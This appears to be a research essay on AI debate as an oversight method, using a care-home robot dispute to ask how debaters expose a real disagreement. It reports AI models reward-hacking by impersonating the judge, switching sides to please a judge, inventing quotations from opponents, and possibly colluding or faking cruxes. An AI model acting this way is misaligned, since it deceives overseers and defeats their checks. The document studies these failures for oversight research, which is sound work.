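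Saved copies of the debaters can stop Alice from changing her definition halfway through, but not from choosing a convenient one at the start. Banning the word "cat" would help, because the judge would then have to ask what the answer is for. For example, a visitor with an allergy cares about the animal's genes, while a burglar cares about its behaviour. The holiday example is harder because no single word causes the problem. One suggestion was to have a third model secretly predict which answer would convince the judge for each order of the arguments. If the predictions changed with the order and kept proving correct, the overseer would know that the order was determining the judge's answer.

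### When the words run out

The exception to the method is the case that matters most for moral questions. A Kantian, who judges acts by duties, and a consequentialist, who judges them by results, disagree about which acts are right. If they can't use the word "right", they can still disagree about what people ought to do. If they also can't use "ought" or any other moral word, they may agree on all the remaining facts and be unable to say what they disagree about. The third step would then class their dispute as verbal.

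Chalmers thinks this would be a mistake, because the two sides have reached a concept so basic that no simpler terms could clarify their dispute. He calls this a bedrock dispute, and suggests that some disputes about consciousness and existence are also bedrock disputes.

So when two people can no longer state their disagreement, they may have been arguing about a word or may have reached bedrock. He offers no mechanical way to tell, but it is useful to ask what depends on the answer. If two people disagree about whether a vehicle is a car but agree about everything else to do with it, usually nothing depends on the answer. A good deal depends on whether the home ought to leave the resident with her robot. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. An overseer who did that to a bedrock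 dispute would discard the disagreement that the debate had just located.

Chalmers also warns against equating bedrock disputes with disputes over brute intuitions. "Conscious" may be a bedrock word, yet two people can argue at length about whether mice are conscious by describing how mice behave. Banning words can show that a dispute is not about words, but it can't show that the two sides have run out of arguments.

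Some philosophers may deny that there is any bedrock and hold instead that concepts form a web, in which "ought" helps to explain "murder" and vice versa, so elimination has no privileged place to stop. Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument against this view. If it is right, the claim on which recursive narrowing ends may depend partly on where the debate began.

### Matched cases

To find out whether an intuition separates them, the debaters can compare two cases that are alike in every respect but one. In the first, the resident thinks the robot is alive, and it calms her. In the second, it calms her just as much, but she knows that it is a machine. Alice accepts both, while Bob accepts only the second. Since nothing else has changed, his objection must have something to do with her false belief. (The debater who added an inaudible sound to the clinic's reminder was using a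 similar technique.)

Another pair of cases may narrow the disagreement further. Suppose the resident found the robot in a shop, mistook it for an animal and brought it home without any involvement from the staff. If Bob no longer objects, he is bothered by the staff's conduct rather than by her mistake itself.

One pair of cases is rarely enough, because features can interact. If Bob objects to a false belief only when the staff bring it about, any pair in which they play no part will make it look as if false beliefs don't matter to him. These two features, the false belief and the staff's involvement, give four possible cases, and five features give 32.

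It is also hard to change only one thing between two cases. Bob may say he accepts that the robot calms the resident equally in both, but still imagine that the resident who believes in the robot is more likely to be upset later. He would then be responding to a suspected difference in the facts, so the debaters should state what they think the facts of each case are before they judge it.

They should also test each other's reasons by imagining cases where those reasons don't apply. If Bob says that the resident may discover the truth and be upset, Alice can ask him to suppose that she never will. If he says that the staff will get used to misleading people, Alice can ask him to suppose that they all retire tomorrow. If he still objects when none of his reasons apply, his judgement probably didn't rest on them. It may be an intuition, or he may have a reason that he hasn't managed to put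 into words.

### Whether argument is over

Fogelin thought that argument cannot resolve some disagreements. He called a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash of framework propositions, the principles that people normally take for granted while they argue about something else. A deep disagreement persists after both sides have answered ordinary criticisms, such as charges of bias or vagueness, and facts do not affect it.

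His main example is affirmative action quotas. Opponents say that quotas benefit some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters can accept this and reply that one group wronged another and owes it redress. The opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while the supporters assume that groups can have them too. He admitted that he saw no way to settle this disagreement.

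This may not be a located clash of intuitions, although it looks like one so far. Fogelin also says that people who look for the source of a deep disagreement do not find an isolated proposition. Behind the claim that a fetus is a person, he finds a whole system of mutually supporting beliefs, models and ways of acting. If he is right, the claim about the fetus may be only the most visible part of a disagreement that has no single source. His two examples might therefore need different diagnoses, even though he calls both deep.

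Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, distinguishes two readings of Fogelin's pessimism. Epistemologists have tended to blame the nature of framework principles, and argumentation theorists the lack of common ground between the two sides.

Feldman replies that two people who disagree about a framework principle, such as whether groups have moral standing, can compare all the evidence that bears on it. Taken together, that evidence supports the principle, counts against it or is neutral. If it is neutral, both people should suspend judgement, and they would then no longer disagree, though the issue would remain open. This is a fair answer to the charge that reasoning can offer no further guidance, but it is less help to a university that has to decide whether to have a quota.

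Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, doubted that the two sides should always retreat to neutral ground. He argued that people who disagree deeply can still expose hidden weaknesses in each other's views and hidden strengths in their own. He thought the debate about quotas had arguably shifted towards a position that both sides could accept for a time. In his account, people often reach shared assumptions by arguing and don't need them all at the start. If he is right, an overseer should treat a clash of intuitions as provisional and reopen the debate when somebody produces a new argument.

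The diagnosis also matters for how the debaters behave. Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, takes Fogelin to suggest that parties to a deep disagreement should abandon reason for non-rational persuasion. That would be dangerous advice for AI debaters, who might be very good at such persuasion, and worse if they had mistaken an ordinary disagreement for a deep one. Lougheed (2018) argues that deep disagreements can benefit research whether or not anyone can resolve them.

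### Evidence or opinion

Whether Alice and Bob should suspend judgement depends partly on whether an intuition counts as evidence. Suppose it does, and people's intuitions about such questions are right 70% of the time. Bob's intuition that happy mistakes are bad multiplies the odds of that claim by 7/3. Alice's opposite intuition, if it is independent and equally reliable, multiplies them by 3/7. The two cancel out, so anyone who started at even odds, including Alice and Bob, should return to even odds and suspend judgement once they know of both intuitions.

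The American philosopher David Lewis, by contrast, calls intuitions "simply opinions" and says the same of philosophical theories, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. For Lewis, a philosopher's goal is to bring these opinions into equilibrium. Beebee (2018) adopts this goal in place of knowledge in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*. She argues that philosophers cannot know many of the claims they make, but can look for equilibria that withstand examination.

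On this view, Alice and Bob might each reach a coherent position, and neither would have to treat the other's opinion like an instrument reading. Lewis recognised that some disputes stay deadlocked. Discussing one of his letters, the University of Manchester (2018) explains that he saw the debate over whether contradictions can be true as a deep methodological disagreement in which neither side could persuade the other.

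Critics of reflective equilibrium object that making opinions fit together does not make them credible. If Bob absorbed his intuition from his parents, finding a principle that matches it doesn't make it more likely to be true. One response is to treat intuitions as somewhat credible from the start. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes an account that treats intuitive moral judgements as foundations that later argument can overturn. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* combines such fallible foundations with coherence and argues that considered judgements are credible enough to start from. Rettig (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that the method doesn't involve intuitions.

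An overseer who treats intuitions as evidence will want to know how reliable they are and how many people hold them independently. Ten copies of one model would not count as ten independent sources. An overseer who treats intuitions as opinions can still count them, but will learn only how common each one is.

### Many small differences

Sometimes the debaters find many disputed claims, none of which matters much. Their combined effect is easiest to calculate in log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), because independent considerations add up on that scale.

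Suppose Alice and Bob weigh ten independent considerations, such as the robot's cost, the family's wishes and the time it frees for staff. On each one, Alice's assessment is 0.4 higher than Bob's in log odds, a small difference, about the same as between 50% and 60%. The ten differences add up to 4, and $e^4 \approx 55$, so Alice's odds are about 55 times Bob's. If their odds are equally far from even on opposite sides, she is 88% confident that the home may leave the resident with the robot, and he is 12% confident.

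Now they settle one consideration completely by meeting halfway. The total difference falls to 3.6, so their odds still differ by a factor of $e^{3.6} \approx 37$, with Alice 86% confident and Bob 14%. They would have to settle nine of the ten considerations before their odds came within a factor of two. In one forecasting study with real disputants, the best crux closed about 5% of the gap.

For each consideration, the overseer can ask each debater how confident they would be if they conceded only that one. If every answer is close to the debater's original confidence, the disagreement doesn't rest on any single consideration.

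Asking for a number is important because a yes-or-no answer can mislead. Suppose Alice's total is 0.3, just enough to say yes, and Bob's is −3.7. If Alice gave way on any one consideration, her total would fall to −0.1 and she would say no. All ten considerations are therefore cruxes for her, but none is a crux for Bob, who would still say no after giving way on nine of them.

The calculation assumes that the considerations are independent. If six of the ten differences come from one conviction, such as a view about what dignity requires in old age, settling that conviction removes 2.4 and leaves a factor of about 5. The debaters should therefore look for a common source before they conclude that there is no single point of disagreement. One way is to judge a matched case in which dignity isn't at stake and see whether the six differences shrink together.

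### A flaw that neither side can find

A debate can also fail to reach the right point when an argument contains hidden errors, a problem Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020. They call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know its conclusion is wrong but neither knows which few of its many steps are flawed.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The honest debater can show with a standard test that it has factors, but the test doesn't reveal them. The dishonest debater says that there is no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which would be able to factor RSA-2048. Splitting the range further doesn't help.

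The researchers thought a judge might see through this example, but as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. The honest arguments looked much like the obfuscated ones. In one pair of honest arguments, each with around 30 claims and less than half finished, the largest disagreement at the endpoints was between about 100% and 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

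Checking endpoints at random is slow. If one of 1,024 endpoints is flawed, a judge has to check 512 of them for an even chance of finding it.

The debaters' probabilities would distinguish such a debate from a clash of intuitions, even though both can end with one debater insisting that the argument holds, the other insisting that it doesn't, and neither able to say more. In a clash, the debaters give very different probabilities to the same claim, while in an obfuscated argument, the objector admits that each step is almost certainly right. The objector can still doubt the whole argument, because if a thousand independent steps are each 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are is only 37%. An overseer should therefore ask for probabilities for both the last claim and the whole argument. It also helps to ask whether either side has a separate reason for its conclusion, as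 the honest debater does in the RSA case.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* responds to the problem by changing who has to find the flaw. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to sub-claims. Alice, the prover, picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The protocol compares that probability with the ones Bob gives to the sub-claim's own parts in the next round, or with a human judgement at the last step. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses them if she was wrong. Guan and Hou tried this protocol on small models.

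Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so he is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same one level down, he is off by at most about one point. Bob wins if neither of them can find a flaw in his probabilities, whereas under the older rules he lost if he could not find the flaw in her argument.

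By the main theorem, an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator, and for any dishonest prover there is an estimator that wins on average without much more computation. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims per step. This factor is about 4,000 when $q$ is four and about a billion when $q$ is ten.

A suitable argument has to be stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims have a limited effect on the conclusion. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. To remove the majority, a critic has to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable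 ones. If the critic picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being discredited but the majority is certain to be lost, so $\rho = 4$.

By the same calculation, a chain of twenty claims that must all be true has $\rho = 20$, because a 5% chance of error in each can add up to certain failure. A conclusion that depends on only one claim has $\rho = 1$. The stability requirement therefore allows a debate that comes down to a single clash of intuitions, but it may exclude a long philosophical argument in which every step has to hold. If the prover has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it, even when the argument is correct and both debaters know it is. The estimator's protection against false arguments doesn't depend on stability.

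The definition in the first version, from 2025, used conditional probabilities, and that version's main theorem contained an error. The July 2026 revision uses the probability of each sub-claim taken separately.

### What a probability means at the endpoint

The theorem treats human judgement as an oracle, a source that returns a fixed yes or no to each question. The estimator's last probability is therefore a prediction of what the human will say. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example debate about code that ends with the question of which version of a software library is in use. A human who checks will get that right, so predicting the human's answer is the same as predicting the correct one.

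This no longer holds if the last claim is that being happily mistaken is bad for the resident. Suppose the overseer picks a judge at random from a group in which 60% think the claim is true. If the estimator says 80%, the prover can call that too high and gain 0.2 points on average. If the estimator says 60%, she gains nothing on average by calling it too high or too low. Training should therefore push the estimator towards 60%, whatever arguments it knows, and even if the claim is neither true nor false.

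A final probability of 60% could then mean that every judge is 60% sure, as they might be about a fact that nobody has checked, or that six judges in ten are certain the claim is true and the other four are certain it is false. The overseer can find out by asking each judge for a probability instead of a yes or no. Unsure judges will give answers close to 60%, while divided judges will give answers close to 0% or 100%. A division like that suggests a clash of intuitions, but judges who meant different things by "bad" would produce the same pattern, so the overseer should ban the word and ask them again.

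## Whether debaters who want to win will expose the real crux

An overseer can ask all the right questions about the last claim of a debate and still learn little, because the debaters chose that claim while trying to win.

Suppose Alice and Bob are still arguing about the care home's robot, and Alice has challenged two of Bob's objections. One is that it is bad for the resident to be happily mistaken, which is a crux for both of them. The other is that staff who tolerate one false belief will get used to misleading people. Bob believes this too, but he would oppose the robot even if it were false. He expects to win 45% of the time if they debate the happy mistake and 75% if they debate the staff's habits. Under the 2019 rules only the last round counts, so Bob should steer the debate towards the staff's habits, which he can do without saying anything false. The overseer may then pay for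 staff training, but Bob will object to the robot as much as before.

Bob could not gain this way in the debate about primes, where he wins only by following Alice's mistake to the end. The branch he must choose to win is also the one where the overseer can find the mistake. When no claim is mistaken in that sense, Bob's best branch is the one where the judge's intuition favours him.

If the judge rules on the original question instead of the last claim, winning the argument about the staff's habits helps Bob only if the judge's answer about the robot depends on those habits. But this rewards Bob for finding the judge's crux, which may not be his own or Alice's. That is useful to an overseer who thinks like the judge, though it could mislead one who wants to know why Alice and Bob disagree.

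### Who chooses the branch

In most recursive protocols, the opponent chooses which sub-claim to challenge. In the OpenAI team's tests, the dishonest debater made this choice. The opponent gains by picking the claim that the other side can defend least well in front of this judge. The debater who splits the argument into sub-claims also gains by hiding a contested premise inside a claim that sounds obvious. For example, Alice might claim that the robot "makes the resident's life better", which covers both the claim that the resident is calm and the claim that her mistake is harmless. Bob would then have to separate the two within the character limit.

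In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice chooses which of her own claims to debate, but she gains only where Bob has mispredicted the judge. The claim she can defend most easily may therefore not be her best choice. If Bob has correctly predicted how judges divide over happy mistakes, she will pass over that claim. She would rather gain 0.3 points from a factual claim that Bob rates at 70% and every judge will confirm. The better Bob gets at predicting judges, the less reason Alice has to raise a familiar moral dispute. An overseer using this protocol should read the probabilities Bob gave to the claims Alice passed over, because one of those claims may involve a clash of intuitions.

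If the judge chose the branch, the debaters couldn't pick a convenient one themselves, but each could still exaggerate the importance of an objection that favours them. The judge may also be unable to choose well, like Barnes's listener, who can't tell which physicist's alleged flaw to look into. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a weaker form of control in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, letting the judge ask questions between rounds. It had no significant effect on accuracy in their preliminary experiments.

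The overseer could also pick one of the challenged objections at random. If there are three and one is the crux, a single debate has a one in three chance of reaching it, and five debates with separate draws have an 87% chance of reaching it at least once. Bob can lower those odds by adding objections that he doesn't care about. Adding two would reduce the chance over five debates to 67%. A small penalty for each objection would discourage this. Random selection is worse for reaching a verdict because it doesn't use the opponent's knowledge of where the error is, so a liar with one false claim among four would avoid having it examined three times out of four.

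### What a winning debater reveals

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model simple enough to work out which facts a debater will bring up. In these "feature debates", a world is a list of features $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, each a number from 0 to 1. The question asks for the value of some function $f(w)$, also from 0 to 1. Both debaters know the whole world, while the judge knows only how likely each possible world is. The debaters give answers $a_1$ and $a_2$, then take turns revealing one feature each for $N$ rounds. Kovařík and Carey assume that nobody lies about a feature, since the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. At the end, the judge works out the expected value $\hat f$ of the function given everything revealed, and the first debater receives

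$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|.$$

The second debater receives $-u_1$, so each wants the judge's estimate to end up closer to their own answer than to the opponent's.

If the answer depends on no more than $N$ features, either debater alone can reveal them all, and the true answer is the best one to give. But if the answer depends on $N+1$ features, the debate can end in the largest possible error.

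How informative a revealed feature is depends on how the features combine. Suppose a claim is true only if three conditions all hold, and each independently has a 50% chance of holding. If one fails, a debater can reveal that and settle the question, just as finding the factor 3 settles that 15 is not prime. But if all three hold, the judge starts with a 1/8 probability that the claim is true, and each condition the honest debater reveals doubles it, to 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1, while the opponent reveals irrelevant features. If the debate lasts only two rounds, the judge stops at 1/2, and no feature in the transcript shows where the two answers diverge.

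In a parity question, the answer depends on whether an odd or an even number of features equal 1. If every combination is equally likely, the judge gives each answer a probability of 1/2 until the debaters reveal the last relevant feature, then becomes certain. Whichever feature comes last will therefore seem to have decided the debate. Kovařík and Carey also describe a version in which the judge expects most features to be 0. That judge becomes confident in one answer, switches to the other when a feature turns out to be 1, and becomes confident again.

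The most favourable case for an overseer is when the pieces of evidence are independent, so their log odds add. Each debater then does best to reveal the strongest evidence for their side. Suppose the evidence for a claim has strengths of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 in log odds, the evidence against it has strengths of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3, and the judge starts at even odds. After one round, the judge has heard the 2.0 and the 1.5 and is 62% confident that the claim is true. All the evidence together would total −0.7, which would make the judge 33% confident. The verdict after one round is wrong, but the transcript shows the strongest consideration on each side.

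Even here, the debaters have no disagreement for the debate to locate. Both know every feature, and when the evidence is independent, both will give the single optimal answer. They reveal the features that would most change the mind of a judge who didn't know them. Kovařík and Carey leave the case of a judge with biased starting beliefs to future work, but debaters facing such a judge would presumably reveal the features that the judge overrates. The judge also can't check a moral premise the way they can check a feature in the model.

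Their model does suggest one practical check, which is to reverse the order in which the debaters speak. If this changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. For example, if the judge's estimate ends at 0.3 in one order and 0.7 in the other, the worst-case error is at least 0.2. An overseer could check the endpoint in the same way, and distrust a last claim that turns up in only one order.

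### Choosing a side to suit the judge

A debater who adapts to the judge might not only choose a convenient branch but also change which answer it defends. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on moral dilemmas and contested matters of opinion. They asked each of four models 300 questions, five times each, and took the most common answer to each question as the model's prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

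Before a debate, a model read a description of its judge and chose which side to defend. Carro and colleagues wrote each description by hand to conflict with the model's belief. A model that put duty above retribution, for example, might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes. The models frequently abandoned their own position for the one the judge seemed to hold, but they rarely abandoned it when they chose without a description. The difference was significant ($p<0.0001$), both in debates and when a single model argued without an opponent.

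The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was not playing these characters. Its instructions told it to be objective, so the models were adapting to an audience that did not exist. The prompt also told the models that their goal was to convince the judge, which makes the result more relevant here because a debater in training has the same goal. If a model will give up its conclusion to please a judge, it seems unlikely to insist on an inconvenient branch, though Carro and colleagues did not test the choice of branch.

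Carro and colleagues also measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. In debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, the ratings ranged from 110.7 for OpenAI's o3 to −88.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four models had higher ratings when defending their own beliefs than when arguing against them. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

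Another possible explanation is that a debater defending its own belief is often defending the judging model's as well. Many of the scenarios, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, have an answer that most people would give, and the debaters and the judging model probably agree about those. The verdicts fit this explanation, since the judging model chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average across 24 judgements of the same scenario, with different debaters and both orders of presentation. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the judging model's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

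An overseer also can't judge whether a debater believes a claim by how well it argues for that claim. When GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it tended to rate those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

### Training for the verdict

The models in that study adapted to the judge without any training in debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained one model to play both sides, Alice and Bob, in debates about competition mathematics. Alice writes a solution and Bob criticises it. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The team compared this with training in which Alice faced the judge alone, and with training on the true answers.

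When Alice trained with only the judge, she learned to exploit its mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. When Bob took part, accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without him and 77.3% when training used the true answers.

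Bob's behaviour matters more for locating disagreements. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did. He learned the same adversarial behaviour whether he was prompted to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, or to give the strongest evidence against Alice. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With a weakened judge, he invented quotations from her solution. If the reward still depended only on the verdict, training would probably override an instruction to name the real crux, just as it overrode the instruction to confirm correct solutions.

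The team accepts some of this by design. In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, it compares Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible regardless of the truth, and says that he may lie. After training, the team keeps only Alice's first answer. That suits someone who wants better answers, but an overseer who wants to locate a disagreement needs the rest of the debate, which the team discards. The team was less happy with Bob's capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. It had to limit his critiques to 150 words, because in early runs without a limit he won on almost every problem.

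In a further experiment, the team rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. He improved slowly and only a little, although in a separate run he learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones quite accurately. Training a debater to recognise where an argument fails may therefore be easier than training it to make a judge see the failure. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which training improved the solutions but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

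Elasky and colleagues did no training. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles to test whether a critic helps a weak judge decide if a stronger model's answer is correct. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, so it never had to defend a position it rejected. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one model defends its own answer without an opponent. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect answers. They also checked how often a judge that reached the right verdict had verified the claims instead of just summarising them.

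| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in percentage points | Verification rate, consultancy | Verification rate, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

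Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairs, and the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so on these tasks one good objection was enough, and the judge didn't need a long exchange to narrow it down.

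In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same researchers describe an objection that changed a verdict. A program had to decide whether a tree with $n$ nodes could have subtree sizes that add up to $s$. It treated $n$ as the smallest possible total, but the correct minimum is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tested $n=3$ and $s=3$, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program. In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed at $n=0$, but the judge dismissed the objection, wrongly writing that the program handled this input separately.

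None of these studies rewarded a debater for finding the crux or measured whether one had found it. The critic that named the correct minimum received no credit for its choice of objection. Carro and colleagues told debaters in their prompts that winning was the primary objective, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did the same.

### Rewarding the location

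One possible test, which none of these studies proposes, is to flip the judge's answer on the last claim and see whether the verdict flips too. It could work as follows:

1. The debaters write down their last claim, $c$, and everything they have agreed on.
2. The overseer gives the original question and the agreed claims to a fresh judge who has not seen the debate, and asks how likely Alice's answer is to be right, supposing that $c$ is true.
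3. The overseer asks another fresh judge the same thing, supposing that $c$ is false.
4. The location score is the difference between the two probabilities, $L = |P(\text{Alice} \mid c) - P(\text{Alice} \mid \neg c)|$.

In practice, the overseer would average over several judges at each step, since two individual judges may differ for other reasons. Suppose judges give Alice's answer 15% if happy mistakes are bad and 85% if they are not, so that claim scores 0.7. If they give 45% and 55% for the claim about the staff's habits, that claim scores 0.1.

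Suppose Bob now receives one point for winning plus $\lambda L$ for the location. Debating the happy mistake, which is the real crux, earns him $0.45 + 0.7\lambda$ on average, and debating the staff's habits earns him $0.75 + 0.1\lambda$. He therefore prefers the real crux once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. A reward that large might weaken his incentive to refute false claims. The overseer could avoid this conflict by running separate debates for the verdict and the location.

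The score also measures what matters to the judges. To learn what matters to Alice and Bob, the overseer can ask copies of them to suppose the same things, as in the debate about the clinic's message. The overseer should not tell the copies anything about a judge, because the models in the study by Carro and colleagues readily changed sides to suit one.

A flip test would catch some objections that are correct but irrelevant. Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer to a mathematics problem through nonsensical steps. A critic can show that such a step is wrong without showing that the answer is wrong. If judges gave the answer the same probability whether or not the step was sound, the objection would score zero.

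Debaters could cheat, though, most easily by naming the conclusion itself or something close to it, such as "it is acceptable for the resident to keep the robot". This would get a high score because the verdict flips perfectly, but the overseer would learn nothing. Bob could do the same less obviously by joining all his objections into one long claim, so the overseer should split it and flip each part separately. He could also name a claim about who is right, such as "anyone who spent a week with the resident would take the robot away". Judges who suppose this is true will side with Bob, but they won't learn what the visitor would have noticed.

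Judges may also change their minds because of a claim that nobody disputes. For example, Alice would also want the robot gone if it gave residents electric shocks. Debaters should therefore earn the reward only for claims to which they give clearly different probabilities. But if both debaters earn points for locating a disagreement, they have a reason to fake one. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters gain an incentive to collude once their rewards no longer sum to zero. The copies could join in by claiming that they would change their minds. Having them argue the original question again under each supposition would make this harder, but not impossible.

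Even honest debaters can get misleading scores. In a parity question, every relevant feature passes the test, so passing doesn't distinguish one from another. A real source of disagreement can also fail the test. Bob may object to the robot both because happy mistakes are bad and because the staff are responsible for this one, and either reason may be enough on its own. If the overseer flips one, Bob still objects because of the other. The overseer would have to flip claims two at a time to find this, and ten claims make 45 pairs.

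## Double crux between two people

Debaters who want to win can also fake a crux if they are rewarded for naming one. Two people who both want to know why they disagree don't need a reward, because each can tell the other what would change their mind. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method for doing this called double crux. Sabien (2016) explained it to the public in *Double Crux* while he was an instructor there.

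### The school uniforms example

Suppose Alice thinks that middle school students should wear uniforms (claim $A$), and Bob thinks they should not. Sabien tells them to look for a second claim, $B$, such that they also disagree about $B$, Alice would give up $A$ if she learned that $B$ was false, and Bob would accept $A$ if he learned that $B$ was true. Sabien's candidate for $B$ is that uniforms soften class distinctions, because they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes.

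CFAR taught the search in five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, as when one person thinks a claim is 60% likely and the other thinks it is 90% likely.
2. Make it concrete by defining terms and choosing a test case. Whether Steve should have said hello in the office yesterday is easier to discuss than whether he should be more outgoing.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists their own cruxes alone, and then the two compare lists.
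4. Imagine that the shared crux is true, then that it is false, and check that the conclusion really would change.
5. Repeat, starting from the crux.

Alice and Bob might begin by asking whether a particular school should require uniforms next year. Alice writes down that uniforms would reduce bullying and help students concentrate. Bob writes down that they would cost families money and do nothing about bullying. Only bullying appears on both lists. Alice imagines that uniforms had no effect on bullying and finds that better concentration alone would not be enough for her to support them. Bob decides he would accept the cost if bullying fell.

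At the fourth step, Alice might claim that bullying would fall by half, and then notice that she doesn't believe it. Sabien describes someone doing this and retreating to a vaguer claim about overt bullying. Bob would then have to check whether the weaker claim was still a crux for him. If it was, they could keep asking why the bullying would stop until they reached a question they could answer by comparing schools.

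In the handbook version of *Double Crux*, published online in 2022, Sabien writes that two people have won when they "agree to the same if-then statements". In this case, the statements are that the school should require uniforms if they reduce bullying, and that it should not if they don't. Bob's crux gives the first statement and Alice's gives the second. They will then agree about uniforms whatever they learn about bullying.

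The two people can succeed without learning anything about bullying or settling their dispute. Sabien counts this as success because they now agree on which of their beliefs depend on which, and can look at the evidence together instead of each keeping their own truth.

This reason is weaker when there is no evidence to examine. Sabien prefers a $B$ that is more concrete than $A$, and recommends repeating the search until it reaches something people can research or test. He also asks participants to believe that almost any well-defined question has a clear-cut answer, even if nobody could ever find it. His examples include how many grasshoppers are alive at this moment and whether orange is superior to green. One reader objected that the question about uniforms has no objectively true answer, because it depends on what "should" means. Sabien replied that people often start with vague claims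 like this and need to work out which specific thing they mean. However, the specific claim they arrive at may still be a moral one.

### Cooperation instead of a contest

Eli Tyre, who has taught the method more than anyone else at CFAR, later reduced it to four moves for a conversation with a facilitator. In the deliberately silly example in Tyre's *The Basic Double Crux pattern* (2020), Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea because it causes cancer, while Alex thinks more people should drink it. The facilitator first checks that Barbra's point is that tea causes cancer, then asks whether she would accept tea if it didn't, and she says she would. The facilitator next asks Alex whether he thinks tea causes cancer, and whether he would oppose it if it did. Alex doesn't think it does, but says he would oppose it if it did. Whether tea causes cancer is therefore a double crux, and they can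 repeat the process on that question. Tyre warns that each move might take fifteen minutes in a real conversation.

| | Debate | Double crux |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next claim | In most recursive protocols, the opponent | Both people, since it has to be a crux for each |
| What each side is rewarded for | Winning the verdict | Nothing formal; each hopes to learn something |
| Judge | A person or a weaker model | None, though a facilitator may steer |
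| What is left at the end | A verdict and a transcript | Shared if-then statements and a claim that may still be in dispute |

The difference in rewards explains much of the rest. Sabien notes that someone who wants to win may hide their true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, hoping that the opponent will waste time on the others. People know the structure of their own beliefs far better than their opponents do, so someone willing to cooperate can save both people that time by saying which point matters.

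However, the method has no defence against a person who names a false crux. Bob would have to take Alice's word for what would change her mind, whereas an opponent in a debate gains by exposing a false statement. Sabien makes good faith a prerequisite, and accepts that people sometimes need to play to win. Some researchers have modelled AI protocols on double crux. An overseer can't assume good faith in an AI model, so such protocols need another way to check the cruxes that the models name.

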